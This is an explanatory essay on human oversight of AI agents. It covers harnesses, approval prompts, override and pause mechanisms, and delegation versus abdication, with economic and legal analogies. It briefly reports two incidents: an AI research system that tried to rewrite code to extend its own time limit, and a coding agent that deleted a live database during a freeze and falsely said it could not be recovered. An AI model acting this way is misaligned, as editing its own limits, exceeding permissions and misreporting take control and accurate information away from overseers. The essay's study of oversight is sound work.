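# Challenging, overriding and pausing autonomous AI systems: when delegation becomes abdication of oversight

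## What does it mean to delegate work to an AI agent and remain in charge of it?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can carry out steps towards a goal as well as describe them. For example, a chatbot can draft an e-mail to a supplier, while an agent can also send it, look up the order, change a record and transfer the money. OpenAI added an "agent mode" to ChatGPT in 2025, and programmers, scientists and office staff now hand agents whole tasks. Human oversight of agents means supervising them so that someone can notice and correct their failures. It ranges from a button that allows or refuses a single action to laws on who must be able to shut a system down.

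Using an AI agent means delegating discretion as well as action, according to *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A driver delegates only an action to a seatbelt, whereas the user of an agent also lets it judge which procedure to follow. The user normally stays responsible for the result, but whether they also stay in control depends a good deal on how the agent is built and how the organisation around it works.

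### How an agent runs

Take an invented wholesaler that buys food from a few hundred suppliers and uses an agent to pay them. The staff give the agent a goal in ordinary language: pay this week's invoices, provided they match what we ordered. Around the model sits a *harness*, the ordinary software that holds the agent's accounts and permissions and executes what the model asks for. A single request by the model for the harness to do something is a *tool call*. The run then goes round in a loop:

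1. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces a plan and a tool call, say a request to look up order 7731.
3. The harness checks that its settings allow the request, runs it, and adds the result to the record: 40 cases of olive oil at £104.50 each.
4. The model receives the longer record and produces the next call, perhaps a payment of £4,180 to the supplier.

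This continues until the model produces a closing message instead of a call, or until the harness reaches some limit on time or spending.

Nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance. An older payment program follows branches that a programmer wrote, and it rejects an invoice that lacks an order number. The agent may instead search by supplier name and choose the closest match, which could be helpful or a mistake. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The model can misread the goal when it forms the plan, and the plan can go wrong when the agent applies it to real files and records.

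The record the model works from also causes trouble, because it mixes the wholesaler's instructions with text from outside. An invoice may include a line announcing new bank details, which might come from the supplier or from a thief, and the model receives it in the same stream as everything else. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, treats this mixture of trusted and untrusted material as normal for such systems.

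### Model and harness

The model cannot pay anyone by itself. It takes in text or images and produces text, and a tool call is text in an agreed format. The harness holds the bank login, and money moves only when the harness runs the call. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between the action a model selects and the permission the system exercises.

A person who wants to intervene can change the agent's instructions or the harness around it. The wholesaler's finance manager can write "never pay more than £5,000 without asking" into the instructions, which makes a payment above that limit less likely. She can also set a £5,000 ceiling in the harness, which will then block any larger payment whatever text the model produces. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which a written specification sets out which tools and data each agent may use,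 and the surrounding software enforces it "without relying on any individual agent's self-restraint". The prototype covers selected parts of the design, so it is evidence that engineers can build such controls, but not yet that the controls work reliably in a busy firm.

A limit set in software helps only if the agent cannot edit it. In 2024, Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from the first idea to the written paper. Passi and Singh recount that when some experiments exceeded the testers' time limit, the system tried to rewrite the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Because the system could edit the code that set the limit, the limit was little better than a written request.

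The harness can confirm that a payment is under the ceiling and goes to a listed supplier, but these checks don't establish that the wholesaler owes the money. An overseer therefore has to check separately that the tools ran properly and that the model asked for the right thing. Chen and colleagues point out that one high-level command is often easier to log than a long string of mouse clicks, but that each mistake then has larger consequences. For example, a tool that pays a whole batch of invoices at once leaves a clear log entry, but a single mistaken use can empty the account.

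### Five kinds of intervention

Suppose only 38 of the 40 cases of olive oil arrived, but the agent still matched the invoice to the order and queued £4,180 for payment.

The finance manager can *inspect* the run by opening the record to see which documents the harness fetched and what it has sent to the bank. Inspecting doesn't change the run, but without it she has no grounds to intervene.

She can *question* the payment by asking why the agent matched the full amount. The model will answer, probably fluently, but Passi and Singh warn against relying on its answer because a model's account of its own steps can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The log of tool calls is better evidence. If it contains no request for the warehouse's delivery record, the agent compared the invoice with the order but didn't check it against the goods delivered. She also needs a *challenge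 path*, a usable way for someone to question an action or decision, get an answer, and have the action or decision changed if it is wrong. The supplier may need one too, in case the agent rejects a valid invoice.

To *override* the agent is to reverse its decision or replace it with a person's own. While the payment is in the queue, the manager can change the amount from £4,180 to £3,971. Once the bank has sent the money, she has to ask the supplier to return £209, and the supplier may dispute it.

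*Narrowing* reduces what the agent may do without stopping it. The manager could set the harness to block payment on any order that lacks a delivery record, or she could take away the payment tool, so that the agent only drafts payments for a person to send. Narrowing applies to later invoices as well, whereas the override dealt with only one.

Finally, she can halt the run. A *pause* keeps the agent's state (which invoices it has matched, which payments are waiting) so that it can resume. A *stop* ends the run and usually also withdraws the agent's access to the bank. The timing can matter a great deal, because if the halt comes after the bank has sent the money but before the harness has marked the invoice as paid, the next run may pay it again. Problems like this are the reason for the idea of a *safe state*, in which a halted system does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerously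 half-done.

### Where the person stands

How readily the manager can do any of this depends on where she stands in relation to the run. There are three usual positions.

She can approve each action before it happens, which people often call "human in the loop". The harness halts and shows an *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow or refuse the agent's next action. In principle this is the tightest control, but it takes a lot of time. If the wholesaler handles 300 invoices a week and each takes four tool calls, she faces 1,200 prompts, which take ten hours at thirty seconds each. Restricting the prompts to payments reduces that to two and a half hours. A prompt also doesn't guarantee that she will examine the action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a blind study in which testers caught a planted dangerous command only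 13.6% of the time.

Or she can let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong. This works only if she knows what to look at, since a raw log moves too fast for anyone to follow. A researcher in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed did this well by checking a single plot while an agent analysed how fruit flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two traces rise and fall together, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. The wholesaler's equivalent might be a running list of payments to bank accounts that changed in the past month.

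The remaining position is to set limits beforehand, leave the agent alone, and audit the work afterwards. Both the limits and the audit are hard to get right. If the instructions are sparse, the agent fills the gaps with guesses, and if they are exhaustive, the staff might as well have done the job themselves. An audit that checks only the result can miss a faulty method. The same laboratory asked an agent to compare the speed of a group of flies with a light on and with the light off, and the answer fell within the permitted tolerance. The team found only by going back through the steps that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average. Similarly, an auditor at the wholesaler who checks only that payments equal invoices will never find the missing olive oil.

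Most firms will presumably mix these. The wholesaler might set a ceiling for everything, require approval above £1,000, and audit a sample of the rest each month.

### Delegation and abdication

*Delegation* means giving another party discretion over a task while remaining able to correct the work or take it back. To do that, the overseer must know what is happening, have the power to change it, and be able to act in time. *Abdication* means keeping the title of overseer without these abilities. Economists who model authority inside firms similarly distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions.

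These three tests closely follow the four components that Passi and Singh think effective oversight needs: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. The first test covers both knowledge and observation. An overseer has to pass all three, because seeing an error doesn't help a person who lacks the authority to act on it.

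To know what an agent is doing, an overseer needs more than access to its records. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The complete log ran to 7,230 words, which hardly anyone would read. What counts as "in time" depends on how quickly an action becomes hard to undo, which the firm can partly control. An overseer has only seconds to stop a payment that is sent immediately, but she has hours if the firm holds it for an afternoon batch.

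Two hypothetical wholesalers, one in Leeds and one in Bristol, use the same AI agent with the same pause button. A fraudster posing as their olive-oil supplier e-mails both to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. Both agents update the record and request payments to the new account.

The harness in Leeds holds every payment until four in the afternoon. The finance manager gets a short list of payments to recently changed accounts, including one to the olive-oil supplier. She pauses the agent, which she may do on her own authority, and rings the supplier on the number in the old contract. Meanwhile her staff pay two urgent invoices by hand, which they still know how to do because they do it one day a month.

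In Bristol, the harness sends each payment as soon as the agent requests it. A clerk whose title is payments supervisor watches a log that scrolls faster than he can read. The pause button works, but using it would hold up every supplier, so he needs a director's consent, and nobody on the staff has paid an invoice by hand for a year. The agent pays a fraudster posing as a supplier, and the clerk finds out three weeks later, when the real supplier rings to ask for its money.

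Unlike Leeds, Bristol has abdicated oversight of the work it delegated, and its clerk will probably also take the blame. Passi and Singh call people in his position a "moral crumple zone", a phrase they take from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, because they are "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

Bristol may still have been right to automate. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks used to, letting it pay small invoices unsupervised may be sensible, and the firm can set money aside for the losses. But the firm cannot reasonably count the clerk as a safeguard. A better agent won't necessarily fix this. Passi and Singh argue that a system that nearly always works can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and stop looking for failures.

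### How long agents now work alone

These distinctions mattered less when an agent worked for a minute or two and then waited for its user. At Monks, the agency business of the marketing group S4 Capital, some runs now last 36 to 48 hours with nobody watching, according to its chief AI and revenue officer in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* (2026). Staff write the requirements beforehand, and the agents check one another's work against them. Most of that work is coding on the agency's own software, and the claim that such runs went on without mistakes comes from the company itself. Runs of that length were far from typical at the start of the year. Anthropic found that even the 99.9th percentile turn in interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted only a little over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes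 the previous October.

People still intervene in many of the longer tasks that agents carry out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the effort of agents in the company's research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI interprets this as showing that agents still need significant human steering. The staff who have to provide it must each keep track of, on average, about three hours of agent activity for every hour they work.

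## Why would a system that nobody can challenge turn delegation into abdication?

The payments clerk in Bristol had a title, a log and a pause button, and he still heard about the fraud three weeks late. He may have been careless. But the firm had also given him little reason to look, since he couldn't stop a payment on his own authority whatever he found. The general argument behind this explanation goes as follows:

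1. Checking an agent's work costs time and attention.
2. People make that effort where they expect it to change the outcome.
3. Without a challenge path, checking cannot change the outcome.
4. So the overseer stops checking and approves by habit.
5. The overseer remains responsible for the result.

Step 4 describes *rubber-stamping*, which means approving a decision without an examination that could have led to refusal. Together, steps 4 and 5 leave a person accountable for decisions they don't control.

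By the definition given earlier, anyone who lacks the power to change what happens has already abdicated. People without that power also tend to lose the knowledge they would need to use it. A clerk who can't stop payments gives up reading the log, and if the director gives him the authority next year, he will no longer know what a suspicious payment looks like.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but the second concerns human motives and could be false of some people or workplaces. Premise 3 is close to true by definition, although whether a particular firm lacks a way to challenge the system is a question of fact. Step 4 follows only if the overseer has no other reason to check, and people sometimes check because of pride, curiosity or fear of an auditor. Whether premise 5 is true depends on the law and the employer.

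Being able to challenge a system doesn't guarantee oversight, because approval can still become a habit. The testers in Anthropic's blind study could refuse the planted commands but missed most of them.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model in which rubber-stamping is rational. It separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions. The paper is about firms, where shareholders have limited control over the board and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

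Suppose the wholesaler needs a new olive-oil supplier and asks its agent to propose one. Several are on offer, and they all look alike until someone investigates. One of them would bring the firm a profit of B, and some would lose it money. The agent has its own favourite, perhaps whichever has the lowest list price. The model needs three more quantities:

- E is the probability that the manager (the "principal") learns what each supplier is worth.
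- e is the probability that the agent learns it.
- a is the share of B that the agent's favourite brings the firm on average. If only two suppliers are worth considering, one worth B and the other nothing, then a is simply the probability that the manager and the agent prefer the same one.

With probability E the manager is informed and picks the best supplier, which contributes E·B. With probability 1−E she is uninformed. If the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite, worth a·B on average, and she approves. She has good reason to, because a supplier she picked blindly might be one of the loss-makers, and refusing would bring in nothing. If neither of them is informed, the firm does nothing and gains nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her investigation, the arrangement is therefore worth

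E·B + (1−E)·e·a·B.

With B = 10 and e = 0.9, if the agent's choices suit the firm fairly well (a = 0.8), a manager who is informed half the time gets 5 + 3.6 = 8.6, and one who never looks gets 7.2. If the choices suit the firm badly (a = 0.4), the first manager gets 6.8 and the second gets 3.6. In both cases, the manager who never looks keeps the right to decide, but the agent has the real authority.

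Aghion and Tirole also work out the case where the principal cannot overrule an informed agent. Her own search then helps only when the agent has found nothing and accepts her suggestion, and the value becomes e·a·B + (1−e)·E·B.

| | Manager never looks | Informed half the time, can overrule | Informed half the time, cannot overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| a = 0.4 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

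For a manager who cannot overrule the agent, looking half the time adds only 0.5, whether the agent is good or bad. Becoming informed for certain is worth (1−a·e)·B to a manager who can overrule, which is 2.8 with the better agent and 6.4 with the worse one. To a manager who cannot, it is worth (1−e)·B, or 1.0 with either agent. If a proper investigation costs 2, she should carry it out only if she can overrule the agent. I think the most worrying result in the algebra is that an overseer who can't overrule has no more reason to watch a bad agent than a good one.

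This supports the step from premises 1–3 to the habit of approving, but it isn't evidence that real supervisors behave this way. Aghion and Tirole assume that people weigh drawbacks against benefits, and they leave conclusive evidence on their predictions to later studies.

A principal can lose real authority without anyone deciding to transfer it. A principal who has too many subordinates or faces a deadline investigates each proposal less. AI agents may create both conditions at once, because they work fast and a firm can run many copies. Researchers still have to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. If the agent shortlists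 three suppliers, the manager may investigate all three thoroughly without ever hearing of a better one.

An uninformed manager still has some power. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify instantly and at no cost, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. If the information is hard, she can withhold approval until the agent has shown that its proposal is not one of the harmful ones. At the wholesaler, a delivery record from the warehouse would serve this purpose, but the agent's own assurance that the goods arrived would not.

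### When intervening does harm

Aghion and Tirole warn against too much interference as well as too little. In their model, the subordinate investigates because he gets a private benefit, b, when the firm adopts his favourite project. He increases his effort until the burden of doing more would outweigh the added benefit, which is proportional to (1−E)·b, where E is the probability that his superior is informed. The more often his superior is informed and overrules him, the less he gains from investigating.

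For example, suppose a manager raises E from 0.5 to 0.6, and her subordinate is so discouraged that e drops from 0.9 to 0.5. With a = 0.8, the value falls from 8.6 to 7.6, even before counting the extra hours she has put in. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always gives its managers somewhat more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. Being overloaded forces a manager to leave people alone, whereas she could break a promise to do so.

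*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the formal vocabulary of delegation carries over cleanly to software, but treats the agent's divergent interests as a separate, substantive assumption. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly suggests that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still do things their users don't want. This hardly matters for the value formula, because the wholesaler loses the same money whether the agent wanted a different supplier or misread the request. The variable *a* can therefore stand for how well the agent's choices fit, whatever the cause of the misfit.

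The warning about initiative applies much less to software, where the main drawback of interfering is lost time. The manager's rejection of a choice last week won't make the wholesaler's agent search fewer suppliers this week, unless someone retrains the agent or puts the rejection into its record. Theorists have used a model called the off-switch game to study a different question, whether an agent would try to avoid being overruled.

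Blind approval is also worse with software than in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the payoffs make a subordinate who has learned nothing prefer to admit it and recommend inaction. An AI agent may well propose something anyway. Spinellis (2026) notes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that people have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in one another, but not fabricated evidence or "fluent reasoning built on a false premise". If the agent guesses whenever it is uninformed, and a guess loses the firm 20 on average, approving its proposals unseen at a = 0.8 is worth 5.2 instead of 7.2.

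### Police patrols, fire alarms and approval rates

Legislators have a similar problem with government agencies, whose staff know far more about their work than the politicians who delegated it. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), some scholars conclude that such delegation is abdication, because they expect the experts to use their knowledge to mislead legislators. Others point to the large amount of oversight legislators do and assume that it is enough.

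Oversight may not require constant watching. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise agencies. In *police patrol* oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list examples such as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, all of which are costly. In *fire alarm* oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies on its behalf. It can then wait for complaints, which McCubbins and Schwartz argue need not be abdication.

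Reading an agent's log is a form of patrol, while a supplier who rings to ask where its money is raises an alarm. The wholesaler in Bristol had such an alarm, but it came three weeks after the money had gone. The people affected by a decision can be very good monitors, since someone whose benefit or insurance claim a machine has wrongly refused often knows it before the office does. But they need to know whom to tell, and whoever they tell needs the power to act. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, how much usable information Congress receives depends on features that Congress itself sets, including how hard it is to raise the alarm.

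Alarms also miss errors that nobody complains about. When the agent paid for 40 cases of olive oil but only 38 had arrived, the supplier gained £209 and had no reason to complain. A firm that relied entirely on complaints would correct its underpayments but not its overpayments, so it would need at least some patrols to find them.

Because a firm can keep control in this quiet way, the number of interventions doesn't show whether it has. Kiewiet and McCubbins made this point about Congress in *The Logic of Delegation* (1991): legislators who rarely intervene may have abdicated, or they may have delegated so well that they rarely need to. The wholesalers' approval rates are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose each agent requests 1,000 payments, ten of which are wrong. The manager in Leeds examines the requests and refuses exactly those ten. The clerk in Bristol refuses ten at random to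 look busy. Both approve 99% of requests, but the manager stops every wrong payment, while the clerk stops an average of one in every hundred wrong payments.

A low refusal rate can even be a sign of control. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for self-censorship, because subordinates won't propose what they know their boss will reject. They also distinguish rubber-stamping from cases where a boss knowingly lets a second-best choice pass because it is unimportant. With software, a clear instruction about which invoices to leave alone could reduce refusals because the system would make fewer bad requests.

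A firm needs to know how often its agent is wrong and how many of those errors the overseer corrects. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a mathematical treatment of delegation in which a corrector reviews only some of the outputs, separates the agent's uncorrected success rate from the quality of what the whole system delivers. If 99% of payments are correct when they go out, the agent may be excellent, or it may be mediocre with a diligent person fixing its errors, and the firm needs to know which before it gives that person another job.

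### How a court distinguishes delegation from abdication

Company law deals with abdication by people who cannot do all the work themselves. A statute in the US state of Delaware requires a corporation's business to be run "by or under the direction of" its board of directors. Boards leave most decisions to executives, and stockholders sometimes sue, claiming that a board has delegated too much.

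The Delaware Supreme Court's *Grimes v. Donald* (1996) concerned DSC Communications, a telecommunications company. Its employment agreement with its chief executive, James Donald, made him responsible for general management. If he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, and the board failed to remedy it, he could treat himself as dismissed. The company would then keep paying his salary, which was more than $650,000 a year in 1992, for up to six and a half years, along with bonuses and other benefits. A stockholder named Grimes argued that the board had made it too expensive to do its own job.

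Grimes lost, although the trial judge, Chancellor Allen, called the clause "ill-conceived". The possible payout was up to $20 million, according to Laster (2024) in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a later Delaware opinion that reviews the case law. Allen accepted that a board may not "formally or effectively abdicate" its duty, and he was willing to assume that a large enough penalty could have that effect. But given the company's financial strength, he found that the facts Grimes alleged didn't show that this penalty did. The Supreme Court agreed. It observed that a board that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles, and that this is an inevitable fact of business life. If an independent and informed board decides in good faith that an executive is worth an expensive contract, it has exercised its judgment.

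In some of the cases that went the other way, a board had bound itself to somebody else's conclusion. In *Field*, the directors agreed to exchange shares at whatever ratio an appraiser set, within upper and lower limits. The court struck this down because they had committed the company before seeing the appraisal. In *Politan*, the problem was the cost, as Grimes had alleged in his own case. The chief executive stood to receive as much as $1 billion if only a third of the board changed. The court found it conceivable that this possible payment had kept the board from nominating new directors, and allowed the claim to proceed.

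These rulings concern boards and people, so they don't settle anything about AI agents, but they suggest asking whether each of the two wholesalers knew what it was handing over and whether it can still reverse that decision without more disruption than it can bear. The Leeds wholesaler can hold a payment until a phone call clears it. The Bristol wholesaler must stop paying every supplier to question one payment, and since nobody there can still pay an invoice by hand, intervening becomes more disruptive every month.

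A competent delegate still has a duty to answer to someone. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Arthur T. Demoulas* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld a board's decision to remove a capable chief executive who had resisted its oversight.

### Responsibility without control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for a person to have morally relevant control of an autonomous system. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it.

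Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The wholesaler has a reason to pay only its real creditors. In Leeds, the agent by itself failed to follow that reason when it requested a payment to the fraudster, but the agent, the four o'clock hold and the manager together did follow it. Nothing in Bristol followed that reason. Tracing also fails in Bristol, because the clerk doesn't understand what he is supervising and the director, who has the authority, isn't looking.

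With a human subordinate, much of the tracking happens through conversation. A manager can ask a new clerk why the firm checks bank details, and correct him if the answer is poor. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* contrasts this with delegating to an AI agent, where the principal has to set out the plans and values behind an instruction in advance, in a form that the agent can track and the principal can later inspect. "Pay matching invoices" may be enough for a clerk with years in the trade. An agent probably also needs to be told that the purpose is to pay for goods that arrived, and which record would prove that they did.

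Employers and courts usually want to name someone responsible, even when there is no suitable person to trace the outcome to. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this situation and discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a collision, but in Elish's moral crumple zone the human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technical system. For the wholesaler in Bristol, what premise 5 describes therefore does further damage, because once the clerk has taken the blame, the firm has an explanation for the loss and less reason to ask why its payments go out immediately.

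### Two objections

Adding a button marked "challenge this decision" is not enough by itself, because the challenge path may itself be nominal. Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when a pause button, approval prompt or progress report gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions needed to act on it. If challenges go to an inbox that nobody reads, checking still can't change the outcome, and premise 3 still applies.

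Laster recounts a case, *Bally's*, in which directors' formal rights gave them little control. A company whose only asset was a casino gave a management firm uninterrupted control of it. The directors kept the right to approve the annual budget, but they could not unreasonably withhold approval. They could terminate the contract only if a lawyer first advised that their duties required it. The judge concluded that they had no power to initiate any action regarding the casino, and he let a stockholder's claim go ahead.

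This objection doesn't refute the argument, because a challenge path is already defined as one that lets someone get a wrong decision changed. But it does make the argument harder to apply. An inspector can easily see that a button exists, but to learn whether it works she has to follow some challenges through and check whether the justified ones succeeded. A challenge path that doesn't work may also be worse than none, because it lets the firm blame the person who didn't press the button.

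The other objection is that sensible people routinely delegate without reviewing each act. Spinellis thinks that much of the resistance to AI delegation resembles a moral panic, and that managers should apply the tests they apply to any delegate: what the task is, what controls exist and who remains accountable. His example of failure, which involves no AI, is Barings Bank. It collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, who effectively controlled both the trading and the back office that processed it, concealed his losses. The inquiry found that the managers had failed to understand the activity, separate the duties or act on warnings, but it didn't blame delegation itself.

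I think this objection is right about single acts. Aghion and Tirole describe such an arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal evaluates the work afterwards and can stop it at a cost. If reversing a payment costs the wholesaler £100 in staff time, the manager should let a £20 error stand and reverse a £4,180 one. Ignoring the £20 error isn't abdication, provided she would find the larger one and could do something about it.

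So the argument has to apply to the whole arrangement, where it is still a real constraint. An overseer who never looks at an individual payment can still lower the ceiling, demand delivery records or take the work back, as long as she learns from audits and complaints when to do so. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, lists contestability with four other conditions: authorisation, bounded scope, oversight that people can follow, and the preservation of their practical capacities. A firm that has stopped reviewing single acts can easily neglect the last condition, because its staff lose the practice they need to judge an audit or take the work back.

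Reviewing the whole instead of the parts works only where the firm can still fix the mistakes it finds. Spinellis would give agents tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and supported by objective checks, and he would not delegate final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions. A monthly audit comes too late to stop a payment to a fraudster. For irreversible payments, the firm needs someone who can refuse each one, and a delay long enough for that person to make a phone call first.

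## How can a person inspect, question, override or narrow what an agent is doing?

A person who can refuse a payment also needs to see information that would justify refusing it. Passi and Singh give four conditions for effective oversight: intervention, control, knowledge and observation. They found that builders of the agent systems they observed tend to concentrate on intervention, and sometimes control, at the expense of knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

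### Inspecting the work

A *plan preview*, now a standard feature of agent products, lists the steps an agent intends to take. It is quick to read, and a person can read it before anything has gone wrong. If the wholesaler's agent proposes to match each invoice to its order and then pay it, the finance manager can see that the plan contains no check on deliveries and add one. But agents often revise their plans as they work, and unless the harness compares each tool call with the approved plan, the agent can depart from it. The manager therefore can't tell from the plan alone whether the agent checked deliveries.

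A person can establish that from the *action log*, a record of each tool call and its result, provided that the harness writes the log and the agent cannot edit it. But the log is hard to read. Passi and Singh found that the evidence a person needs is often scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's stored memory. It is also hard to see in a scrolling log when an agent picks up a false figure from one tool and carries it into later steps.

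A *summary* is shorter, but one written by the agent will probably have the same gaps as its work. An agent that never considered deliveries is unlikely to mention them. An ordinary program can compile a safer summary directly from the log, such as the short list in Leeds of payments to recently changed accounts. A *diff* shows a record before and after the agent's changes, side by side. It would show in one line that the olive-oil supplier's account number had changed. For the short delivery, it would show only an invoice going from "unpaid" to "paid £4,180", which looks fine.

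In a study that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, Passi and Singh found that an agent's run can look orderly and still hide a lot. They observed team meetings at a computational biology laboratory and discussed the work with the team's members. The biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do ordinary research tasks. They turn a piece of lab work into a repeatable task, run agents on it under fixed conditions, and then examine the outputs, logs and failures.

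In one task, an agent has to label moments in a video of a fruit fly as *stance*, when a leg is on the ground, or *swing*, when the leg is moving through the air. The agent calculates the speed of the leg tip, smooths out the noise and labels anything slower than 20 millimetres a second as stance. The labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so a second file records whether it is walking in each frame. The lead researcher described an error that can misalign the two files. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, also common in laboratories, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two languages without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame.

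Here the goal and the plan are right, but the execution contains an error. The code runs without an error message, the plot looks plausible, and even the check that the left and right legs alternate can pass. To catch the error, somebody has to know that counting works differently in the two languages and check for that specifically. The wholesaler could have a similar problem if a spreadsheet's header row led its agent to match every invoice to the delivery on the next line. This evidence is qualitative and much of it comes from one laboratory, so it explains how such errors escape notice but not how common they are.

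Monitoring an agent's intermediate steps takes more resources than checking its results, but *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, considers it essential for work that is long-running or critical, or where the method matters as much as the outcome. Monitoring is harder when agent A gives work to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C, because A may have no access to C's records. The paper suggests that B monitor C and send A a signed report, for example, that the sub-task is complete with a quality score of 0.87. The signature proves that the report came from B, but the score is only as reliable as B's checking, so the paper also proposes that a trusted third party certify how B checks.

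### Asking the agent why

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. It did so during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change to live systems. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as quoted by Tom's Hardware, and that it had run unauthorised commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

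The agent also replied that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. But Lemkin recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known then what he now knows about such systems.

Logs can show which commands the agent ran, but they can't confirm its claim that it panicked. The model may have made that claim because it was trained on human writing, and a person who had deleted a database might say the same thing.

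A model's explanation can be wrong even in an uneventful run. When the finance manager asks why the agent paid the full £4,180, the harness sends the model the record of the run with her question added at the end. The model then produces a likely answer, as a stranger who had read the log might. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, points out that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. They can also give coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to please the user or invent things.

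Asking an agent in advance for its reasons can change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models that only had to make choices under risk with models that also had to give a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical one. Asking for one sentence moved most of the conversational models closer to the choices of a textbook rational agent, and asking for the longer explanation often moved them back. A firm that adds "explain each payment" to its instructions may therefore slightly change how the agent decides, for better or worse.

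The manager can still use the agent's answer as a lead. She can check it against the log, as with the missing delivery record, and if the agent cites a clause in the supplier's contract, she can read that clause. These checks take a minute or two and would settle many disputes at the wholesaler.

When an agent reads several documents and then acts, a person needs to rerun the task with one input changed to find out what caused the action. Suppose the agent explains that it paid an invoice because the account number matched the one on file. A technician copies the records as they stood, replaces the payment tool with a dummy so that no money moves, and changes only the account number on the invoice. Since a model's output varies from run to run, he tries each version 20 times. If the agent requests payment in 19 of the original runs and 18 of the altered ones, the account number hardly mattered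 and the explanation was wrong. If it requests payment in only 2 of the altered runs, the results support the explanation, at least for invoices like this one.

Researchers use the same idea to test explanations in bulk. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had ten models rewrite an input so that their own answer to it would change, then checked whether it did. The tasks were short, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and the models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old. But anyone can ask a payment agent the same question. If asked what would have stopped it from paying for the olive oil, the wholesaler's agent might well answer "a short delivery", even though the delivery was short and the agent requested payment anyway.

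*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes another test, in which a second model reads the first model's explanation and uses it to predict how the first will answer a changed question. An explanation that describes what drives the answers should make them easier to predict.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such measurements. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing methods for measuring whether an explanation is faithful don't suit self-explanations. Agents add a further difficulty because an explanation has to account for a whole sequence of actions, and *From Features to Actions* (2026) observes that developers rarely build counterfactual checks into complete agent workflows. The wholesaler would probably have to set up its own reruns, which is worth the effort for a disputed £4,180 but not for £20.

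### Refusing, editing or taking over a step

Once the manager has found the mistake, she needs a way to correct it before the money goes out. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers two ways to do this in Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents.

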